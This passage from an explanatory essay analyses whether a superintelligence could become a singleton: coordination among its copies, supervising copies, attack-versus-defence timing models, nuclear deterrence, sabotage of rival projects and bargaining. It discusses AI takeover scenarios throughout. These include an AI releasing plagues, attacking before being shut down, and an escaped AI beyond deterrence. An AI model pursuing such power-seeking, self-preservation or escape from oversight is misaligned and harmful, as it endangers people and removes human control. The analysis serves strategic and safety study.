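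Telling models that they are playing themselves has unpredictable effects. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, paired different models in a 20-round game and sometimes told each that its opponent was itself. In every round, players chose how many of 10 points to put into a shared pot, which grew by 60 percent before the players split it equally. Being told this about their opponent changed models' average contributions by up to about 4 points, in either direction. When both players had instructions to be selfish, GPT-4o contributed 3 points more when told it was playing itself. After the researchers reworded the instructions and stopped repeating the opponent's name, the difference almost disappeared.

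Real copies did somewhat better. In groups of four, Claude Sonnet 4 contributed up to 2.5 points more when it knew it was playing with itself and had instructions to put the group first. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared 25 models across ten games and found that most cooperated with copies of themselves at least as much as with other models.

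To act as one agent, the copies must also divide up the work, which requires them to make different choices. Ballestero and colleagues asked 16 models and 301 people to name things such as a city or a colour. The table shows how often two copies of a model, or two people, gave the same answer.

| Instruction | Two copies of a model | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| Just pick an answer | 58% | 14% |
| Match the other player | 72% | 31% |
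| Differ from the other player | 27% | 4% |

Copies of a model are much better than people at matching each other and much worse at differing from each other, but the models varied widely. When they were supposed to differ, two copies of Gemma 3 27B still matched 93 percent of the time, while two copies of DeepSeek-R1 matched only 11 percent of the time.

Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, found a similar pattern when they told 13 models that the other players were running the same model. They scored results from −1 for the worst joint outcome to 1 for the best, with 0 for the outcome standard game theory predicts without coordination. Several small models scored below −0.5 in games that reward players for choosing differently, while two much stronger ones, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, did well. When teams of two or three agents played each other with three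 possible actions, nearly every model scored below 0 in most games. The researchers left the two strongest models out of the team games because of cost, so these results may be weak evidence about more capable systems.

A superintelligence's copies could usually coordinate by talking to each other or by using serial numbers, so that copy 417 takes job 417. Their difficulty in making different choices would therefore matter mainly if an opponent cut the connections between them. A greater limitation is that these games involve only points or trivial choices, so they don't test whether a copy would give up its computer chips, or accept deletion, for the sake of the others.

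### Expanding fast or supervising closely

Shulman's resets would limit drift, but each would also erase what the copy has learned since its last saved state. Suppose a superintelligence runs a million copies. Each has a 1 in 100,000 chance per day of acquiring goals of its own, and each needs two hours to relearn its job after a reset.

| Time between resets | Working time lost | Copies with altered goals at any moment |
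|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 25% | about 2 |
| 1 day | 8% | 5 |
| 1 month | 0.3% | 150 |
| 1 year | 0.02% | about 1,800 |

A copy can't relearn a year of research in two hours, so daily resets are less practical than they seem. The superintelligence could save a copy's state after the copy learned something important, but that might also save any change in the copy's goals.

The superintelligence could instead assign some copies to watch the others. If growth depends on what the copies earn, using a third of them as supervisors would make each doubling take 50% longer. Twenty doublings that would have taken three days each would then take 90 days in total instead of 60. The supervisors would also share the workers' blind spots. Supervisors built from a different model might notice more, but the superintelligence would have less reason to trust them.

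A superintelligence would find its copies hardest to supervise on computers it had rented or seized to expand quickly. The owners of those computers could pause a copy, study it, retrain it and let it return to its group. The superintelligence could reduce this risk by checking every returning copy or by waiting for hardware it fully controlled, but either would take time.

### How much unity a singleton needs

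A singleton needs less unity than a superorganism, because Bostrom's definition requires unity only at the top level. Most copies could compete and even cheat one another, much as companies do in a country with working courts. Hanson thinks property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the benefits that Shulman expects from shared values, and a singleton could enforce those rights and contracts.

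Only the copies that control the weapons, the power supply, the model weights and the supervision of everyone else must stay loyal. If 1,000 of a million copies held these roles, the superintelligence could reset them all every day and lose little. But these copies would also be the best placed to seize power, and if they were identical, one flaw could make them all disloyal at once.

Shulman describes a possible safeguard, designed for treaties between rival superorganisms. Copies from each side would form joint monitoring teams, and any member could raise the alarm on its own. He thinks such teams could eventually bind many superorganisms into one singleton. A single superintelligence could use the same method to guard against its own copies, but it would have to share top-level control with minds unlike its own.

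## Whether a head start is long enough to shut out rivals

The argument's fifth premise is that the superintelligence could stop its rivals before they could resist. Even a perfectly united superintelligence would have to do this to become a singleton. Bostrom's 2014 book treats this largely as a matter of timing. If takeoff is short compared with the usual gap between projects, the first project finishes takeoff before the next has properly started it, but if takeoff lasts years and the gap is a few months, several projects go through it at the same time.

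Bostrom also argues that a lead can be worth more at the end of takeoff than at the beginning. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein quote his example, in which takeoff lasts a year and the frontrunner enters it six months ahead. The frontrunner needs nine months to reach the crossover, after which the AI does most of the work of improving itself, and three more to become a strong superintelligence. It is therefore a strong superintelligence by month 12, while the follower still depends mainly on human researchers until it reaches the crossover in month 15. Bostrom thinks this would give the frontrunner a decisive strategic advantage.

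The result depends heavily on the lead being six months. With a two-month lead, which is closer to the measured gaps between today's leading developers, the follower would pass the crossover in month 11, before the frontrunner had finished.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States had a much longer lead in nuclear weapons, but it never used its monopoly of 1945 to 1949 to take over the world. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment gives some of the reasons in an interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez. American leaders didn't think the public would tolerate an unprovoked nuclear attack, didn't want another war, and didn't want the world to see them as the aggressor.

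Some people did argue for using such leads. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recall in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. In the early 1960s the American government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme.

Bostrom expects an AI to be less inhibited than human organisations, which, as *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* summarises his view, hold back partly because they are confused, uncertain and badly coordinated, and don't try to maximise anything. A reader in the discussion under Grace's summary of the book suggested that the United States would have refused a 50-50 gamble between world dominance and destruction, while an AI that cared about the resources of the whole universe might accept it. Grace added that even if the United States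 could have dominated the world, a small group within it would have struggled to do so. A president needs generals, pilots and engineers to cooperate, but an AI with loyal copies might not need anyone's consent.

Even the nuclear monopoly shows that a breakthrough may not bring power immediately. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* points out that chemists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but nobody had a bomb until 1945. It argues that rivals can use such a delay to look for a way to resist, which usually takes less time than learning to dominate.

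### The Lag-Attack-Defense model

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein turn this into a race between attack and defence. In their model, two power-seeking AIs go through takeoff one after the other. The first prepares an attack, meaning anything that would permanently disempower a rival that has no defence. The second prepares a defence. The model has four quantities, all of them lengths of time:

- **takeoff time (TT)**, from an AI's creation until it is acting on its own goals and can start preparing an attack or a defence
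- **lag time (LT)**, between the start of the first AI's takeoff and the start of the second's
- **attack time (AT)**, to plan and carry out an attack after takeoff
- **defence time (DT)**, to plan and put in place a defence after takeoff.

The first AI can strike at time TT + AT. The second is safe from time LT + TT + DT. So the first one prevails if

TT + AT < LT + TT + DT, or AT < LT + DT

Takeoff time cancels out, so a one-week takeoff and a ten-year takeoff produce the same winner if the other three times are the same. This contradicts Bostrom's emphasis on a short takeoff.

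The condition can also be written as AT − DT < LT, which means the lead has to be longer than the extra time an attack takes compared with a defence. If an attack takes no longer than a defence, a lead of an hour is enough.

Nobody knows these times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model each as a normal distribution with a mean and a standard deviation (SD). The first two rows below are their cases, and the third is the second case with more uncertainty about the attack time. The unit could be days or weeks, if used throughout.

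| Lag time | Attack time | Defence time | Chance that one AI prevails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (SD 3) | 6 (SD 1) | 3 (SD 1) | nearly 1 |
| 15 (SD 3) | 30 (SD 3) | 3 (SD 1) | about 0.003 |
| 15 (SD 3) | 30 (SD 12) | 3 (SD 1) | about 0.17 |

In the second row, the defender is ready after 18 units on average and the attacker after 30. The attacker has only a tiny chance of being ready first because the distributions are narrow. Someone who thought the attack might take anywhere from a few units to fifty should put that chance at about one in six, as in the third row. Being nearly certain of either outcome therefore requires fairly precise knowledge of how long an attack by a superintelligence would take, which nobody has.

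Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also give a rougher method that only requires guessing which of the times is longest. The leader always wins if either the lag or the defence time is longer than the attack time. Someone who expects the lag to last months and the attack and defence to take days might give these cases a combined probability of 92 percent. In the remaining 8 percent, the leader might or might not win.

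If the lag stays the same, speeding up both AIs equally can help the attacker. Suppose an attack takes 100 days, a defence takes 50 and the lag is 20. The defender is ready on day 70 and survives. If both AIs work ten times as fast but the lag is still 20 days, the attack takes 10 days and the defender needs 25, so the attacker wins. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest helping the defender by limiting both systems' resources, which would slow the attack and the defence without lengthening the lag. But faster progress may also shorten the lag, as Kokotajlo found when he corrected his own argument about leads.

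### What changes when the assumptions go

The simple model makes eight assumptions. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein work out what happens without the first four, and only sketch the rest.

| Assumption | Effect of dropping it |
|---|---|
| The leader attacks and the follower defends | The follower may attack too, but wins only if AT + LT < DT, so it usually does better to defend |
| Both act automatically | The leader attacks only if the prize is worth the risk of failure |
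| Each knows who is ahead | An AI that may be behind has more reason to defend |
| There are two AIs | The leader must defeat every rival, so a single winner becomes less likely |
| A finished defence always works and an unfinished one never does | Relative strength matters, and so does the course of takeoff |
| There is one round | A failed attack could lead to further rounds |
| Neither knows what the other has chosen | Signs of an attack could prompt the follower to defend |
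| They can't bargain | Several AIs are more likely to survive if agreements hold |

Most of these changes favour the follower. The fifth could favour the leader, and it explains the disagreement with Bostrom. In his example, the frontrunner wins because it is far stronger than the follower during the critical months. The simple model leaves out strength because it assumes that a completed defence stops any attack. If a strong superintelligence could break through a weaker AI's best defence, a takeoff that widened the gap in ability would matter.

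The model also assumes that the follower can't begin a defence until its own AI has finished takeoff. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that human engineers could give the follower a head start by finding and repairing weaknesses. If they begin H days before that takeoff ends, the leader needs AT < LT + DT − H. With the average values in the first row of the earlier table, a head start of more than 57 days would save the follower despite a lag of 60 days. Armies and security companies have had decades to prepare, but not against a superintelligence, so whether their existing defences would work against one matters more than the size of H.

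### Is attack faster than defence?

In cybersecurity, attack seems to be easier than defense when both sides put in little effort. Suppose a system has 1,000 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each have time to find one. The attacker succeeds unless both find the same flaw, a 1 in 1,000 chance. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* calls this the "many-to-one" problem, because the defender must protect every weak point and the attacker needs only one success.

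The advantage can shift toward the defender as both sides invest more. If the attacker and defender each independently find half of a program's 1,000 flaws, the attacker knows about 250 that the defender hasn't fixed. If each finds 99.9 percent, the attacker knows about one. At 99.99 percent, there is about a 10 percent chance that the attacker knows any unfixed flaw. So very capable AI could make software safer, but only if the defender's AI is nearly as good as the attacker's. If the defender found 99 percent of the flaws and the attacker found almost all of them, about ten would stay open to attack.

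An attack in the model's sense also has to disempower the rival permanently, and breaking in is only part of that. A company whose data centre goes down can restore its weights from a backup, and a government can disconnect its most important machines. The attacker would have to keep finding backups and preventing repairs, and some of that may require people or robots on site. The attack time could therefore be much longer than the time needed for a hack.

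If defence turns out to be easier, there is also less reason to attack first. *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* observes that only a side that couldn't defend against the other's attack needs a crippling first strike.

Kaj Sotala argues in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* that an AI could gain a decisive advantage from a fairly small edge in one offensive ability, if that edge let it overcome everyone's defences. It would not need a sudden takeoff or superiority in every field. In his example, an AI that is very good at biological warfare and reasonably good at logistics releases plagues, then uses drone factories it bought legally to take over what people have abandoned.

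Sotala adds that such an AI would have to be able to rebuild afterwards, because it would still need electricity when people were no longer running the power stations. Its values would affect how capable it had to be. An AI that only wanted to calculate digits of pi might accept the destruction of civilisation, but one that wanted living people to be happy would need a gentler and probably more difficult method. If people threatened to shut it down, it might attack before it was sure it could rebuild.

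He is right that a narrow advantage could be enough to destroy an opponent, but a singleton also has to control what comes afterwards. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) defines decisive strategic advantage more strictly, as having effective countermeasures against every possible move by opponents. A plague, for example, wouldn't infect a rival AI. It could disable that AI only by killing or incapacitating the people who kept its data centres running, and it would be less effective the more automated the data centres were.

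### Nuclear retaliation

A rival with nuclear weapons already has a powerful defence. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence would give a country a decisive military advantage only if it improved military capability very suddenly and could undermine other countries' ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

In the interview with Rodriguez, recorded in November 2025, Winter-Levy and his colleague Nikita Lalwani consider how AI might do the second. It could locate every weapon so that a first strike destroyed them all, disable the networks that carry the order to launch, or improve missile defences enough to stop any remaining missiles. They think all three would be extremely hard. Finding submarines is the clearest example, because seawater blocks radar, the oceans are vast and noisy, and the boats are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one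 another.

If a country has ten submarines at sea, the attacker would need to find all ten at once. With a 95 percent chance of finding each, it would have only a 60 percent chance of finding them all. At 99 percent each, the chance is still only 90 percent, and one surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. These figures hold only if the searches are independent, but a single breakthrough might reveal all the submarines, and a single successful trick might hide several. Nobody could rehearse the attack on the real target. The defender could also cheaply add to the attacker's doubts by covering roads with netting, building decoy missile launchers, or playing recordings of submarines underwater.

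Winter-Levy says the outcome depends on whether AI improves faster than threatened countries can adapt. A network of sensors across the ocean floor would be visible, so other countries would have time to respond. But if an AI became much better at interpreting data a country already collects, its rivals might not know they had become vulnerable. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that a takeoff lasting months to years would probably give China time to notice and respond, unless capability jumped unexpectedly. It also notes that countries can keep nuclear command systems physically disconnected from other networks.

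These are strong reasons to doubt a quick conquest of nuclear powers, but weaker reasons to expect rival AI projects to survive, because a country would be very unlikely to start a nuclear war over a training run that had failed for unknown reasons. A leader might hold its competitors back for years through sabotage too minor or too ambiguous to provoke retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "subnuclear dominance" and distinguish it from a strategic monopoly, which would also overcome nuclear deterrence. Under subnuclear dominance, another state could still destroy the leader, so only a strategic monopoly would meet Bostrom's definition of a singleton, which must be free of threats to its existence.

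Deterrence also assumes that the opponent has a known location and something to lose. If a government owns the AI, a rival can threaten that government's cities. But an AI that had escaped its owners might care only about its hardware, some of which could be inside the country making the threat.

### Coalitions

Weaker rivals could join forces. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention models from the economics of conflict in which each side's chance of winning depends on its relative strength. In one simple version,

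chance of winning = L² / (L² + R²)

where L is the leader's strength and R is its opponent's. Suppose the leader has a strength of 4 and five rivals have a strength of 1 each. Against any one of them it has a 94 percent chance, so it has a 74 percent chance of defeating all five in turn, even if it gains nothing from its victories. If they fight together, its chance is only 39 percent. The leader would therefore want to act before a coalition formed, or to prevent one from forming by offering some of the members a better deal.

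The leader could also have allies. Readers of Grace's summary debated how a few hundred Spaniards had conquered the Aztec and Inca empires. Some credited Spanish technology, while others credited epidemics and the many local people who joined the Spaniards against their own rulers. Kokotajlo replied that an AI would have human allies too, and that its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them and somehow ending up in charge.

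Several strong powers don't necessarily keep one another peaceful, either. In the experiments in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), language models chose in each period whether to attack or do nothing, and the game ended as soon as anyone attacked. Multipolarity, which meant more players, raised the probability of war by 16.3 percentage points. Part of the rise may simply come from having more players who could start a war. But a world with many superintelligences would also have more potential attackers, and a war between them could leave one winner.

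### Stopping the leader before it is ready

Rivals could also sabotage the leader's project before it produces a superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that they would, because a superpower that saw another racing for dominance would expect to lose its independence if the project succeeded, or to share the consequences if the builders lost control of their AI. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could start with spying, bribed insiders and subtle damage to training runs, then escalate to open cyberattacks on the project's power and cooling, and finally to missiles.

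*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the leader couldn't protect its data centres from rivals' attacks. Data centres above ground can't withstand hypersonic missiles. Building them deep underground might take three to five times as long and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and rivals could sabotage the site during construction. The paper predicts that states will not openly seek a monopoly, because everyone would know about these weaknesses.

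If rivals can intervene during takeoff, its length no longer cancels out. Measured from the start of takeoff, the leader is safe only if

TT + AT < time for rivals to notice + time for them to act

Suppose a leader's rivals need three months to notice and two more to act. If the leader's takeoff lasts 12 months and its attack takes one, it needs 13 months, and its rivals have plenty of time to stop it. If takeoff lasts one month, the leader needs only two, and its rivals are too late. Bostrom's emphasis on a short takeoff is therefore right where governments are watching, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's result holds only where nobody can interfere before takeoff ends.

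MAIM's weak point is the time a government might take to notice a rival's dangerous project. Most of the evidence would be inside a company's computers, and an ordinary training run might look much like a dangerous one. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* warns that each side would scrutinise the other with near-paranoid intensity, which could create "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Because waiting for certainty might take too long, a government might act on suspicion and start a war over an ordinary chatbot upgrade.

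American companies are automating more and more of their AI research, and there is no sign yet that fear of sabotage is holding them back. That doesn't refute MAIM, which is mainly about research done entirely by AI. But a single act of sabotage might delay the leader by only a few months. A leader whose weights survived in a hidden backup could start again if it could get other chips.

Katzke and Futerman agree that a race would invite attack, but they think states could avoid one. They describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to race. Suppose two states each get 4 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. A state that thinks the other will hold back with probability *q* does better to hold back when

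4*q* > 3*q* + (1 − *q*), or *q* > 50%

Restraint and racing are both stable here, and each state's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes a similar situation between a powerful AI and human authorities, with one equilibrium in which neither attacks and another in which both do. But the first state to build a superintelligence might value sole control far above shared peace. If racing alone were worth 10 instead of 3, each state would race regardless of what it expected the other to do.

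Believing in a decisive head start also makes people more willing to act. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants advised the American government after the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as people across most tasks. Participants who thought AGI would give an advantage to whoever had it first recommended a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures.

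### When a government turns on its own company

A leading company also faces a threat at home, not just from foreign powers. In a 2014 comment on Grace's summary, Christiano wrote that an economically dominant firm was much more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to get away with stealing the world's resources. He saw an exception if the importance of some resource changed abruptly, because a company might then go from 0.01 percent of the world's resources to 90 percent before anyone had thought of confiscating them.

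In June 2026 the American government moved quickly to restrict advanced AI models. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), the Commerce Department used export controls on June 12 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare describes the result as a licensing system in practice, although the executive order on the subject disclaims any licensing requirement.

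So a government can take a leading company's best products off the market without a war or a new law. But unless the order also covered internal use, the company could keep using the model for research, without exposing it to competitors who wanted to distil it. The government must also know that the model exists, which is easier when the company is trying to sell it.

Government intervention might not prevent a singleton, either, because a government that seized the first superintelligence could use it for its own purposes. Katzke and Futerman warn that a system strong enough to defeat foreign armies would give whoever controlled it unprecedented power at home. State control would then change who ruled, and might even bring a singleton closer, because a government, unlike a company, has an army.

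### Does being first give lasting power?

*Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, a 2026 paper by Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that a country can fail at several steps between building better AI and winning. It has to develop the AI, put it to use, gain a particular competitive advantage from it, and then turn that advantage into victory over an opponent who is trying to prevent it. Lohn expects AI to be decisive in only a few cases, because of the opponent's countermeasures and limits on everything other than AI. The lead in AI may also be "too small and fleeting" to decide much.

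Better technology doesn't always bring political control. Winter-Levy points out that the United States had far better technology than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan and still failed to impose its political preferences after many years. But a superintelligence might be better at politics than the American government was, and it might not care about the losses that made Americans give up. *Superpowers and AGI*, from the Center for a New American Security, also doesn't assume that building AGI would automatically bring geopolitical dominance, and sets out ways the United States or China might gain or lose influence from it.

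Sytsma (2026) of RAND modelled two competing economies in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, running thousands of simulations with widely varying assumptions. The model tracks the gaps between the economies in technology, adoption and hardware. Some forces widen these gaps. For example, wider adoption produces experience that improves the technology, and profits pay for more hardware. Other forces, such as the spread of technology to the follower, close them. In one broad group of simulations, early leads faded. In the other, the forces that widen the gaps passed a threshold, and even modest leads grew into extreme dominance.

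A much simpler version shows why the threshold matters. If feedback adds 30 percent a year to the leader's advantage and diffusion removes 20 percent, the advantage grows by about 10 percent a year and doubles in a little over seven years. If the two figures are reversed, it halves in under seven years. A small difference in these rates changes who wins in the long run, but the leader would have to stay ahead for decades at these rates before its economic advantage became overwhelming.

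Sytsma finds that an intelligence explosion is sufficient but not necessary for lasting dominance, which is the economic counterpart of Sotala's point. A follower can more easily delay or prevent dominance that comes from accumulating hardware and experience, especially if it acts while the gap is small. An intelligence explosion is generally hard to stop once it has begun. The model assumes that AI can fully replace human workers and that nobody loses control of it, so it doesn't estimate how likely either is.

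Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, reports on another RAND paper, about American strategy for superintelligence. The paper lists five main uncertainties, including whether one actor can gain a decisive strategic advantage, and recommends that the United States keep its options open.

### Would it want to exclude its rivals?

A superintelligence that could shut out its rivals might still decide not to. In the version of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model that includes choice, the leader compares the value of victory (V), of a failed attack (F) and of not attacking (N). If *p* is its chance of success, it attacks when

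*p* × V + (1 − *p*) × F > N, or *p* > (N − F) / (V − F)

The table gives three examples, with victory worth 100 in each.

| Situation | No attack | Failed attack | Attacks if its chance of success exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little trade, little retaliation | 20 | 10 | 11% |
| Valuable trade with rivals | 80 | 10 | 78% |
| Little trade, severe retaliation | 20 | −100 | 60% |

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect victory to be worth far more to the leader than coexistence, because a surviving rival might overtake it or, as Tyler also argued, obstruct it. They therefore predict that leaders would almost always attack unless failure carried a heavy penalty. The first row supports them, but their prediction depends on their assumption that the AI is power-seeking.

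Whether the AI fights or accepts a deal also depends on how it values additional resources. Suppose a deal guarantees it 30 percent of the world's resources, while fighting gives it a 50 percent chance of getting everything and a 50 percent chance of getting nothing. An AI whose satisfaction rises in proportion to its resources prefers to fight. If its satisfaction rises with the square root of its share, the fight is worth 0.5 and the deal about 0.55, so it prefers the deal. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest designing AIs that stop gaining much from more resources, or that care less about the distant future. A developer who expected to win the race would have less reason to design its AI this way than its competitors would like.

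War also destroys things, so both sides could usually do better by agreeing in advance on a division that reflects their strength. Suppose they are dividing resources worth 100, the leader has an 80 percent chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. On average, war would leave the leader with 70 and the follower with 10. Any agreement that gives the leader between 70 and 90 is better for both.

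The agreement is hard to keep. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein draw on the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that rational opponents may fight if they have reasons to hide their true strength or can't trust each other to honour a deal. If the leader's advantage is growing, it might have a 95 percent chance of winning a year later. The follower could then expect to lose 5 by fighting, so the leader could demand everything. A follower that foresees this does better to fight now, when it can still expect to gain 10. If the leader's advantage is shrinking, the leader has a reason to attack before the chance disappears.

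AIs might be able to solve this problem better than governments can. They could inspect each other's code, or jointly build a system that enforced the agreement and that none of them could switch off. If the agreement covered weapons, territory and the creation of new AIs, and nobody could leave it, it would create a singleton. But the first superintelligence would share control of that singleton with the rivals it had failed to exclude or hadn't bothered to.
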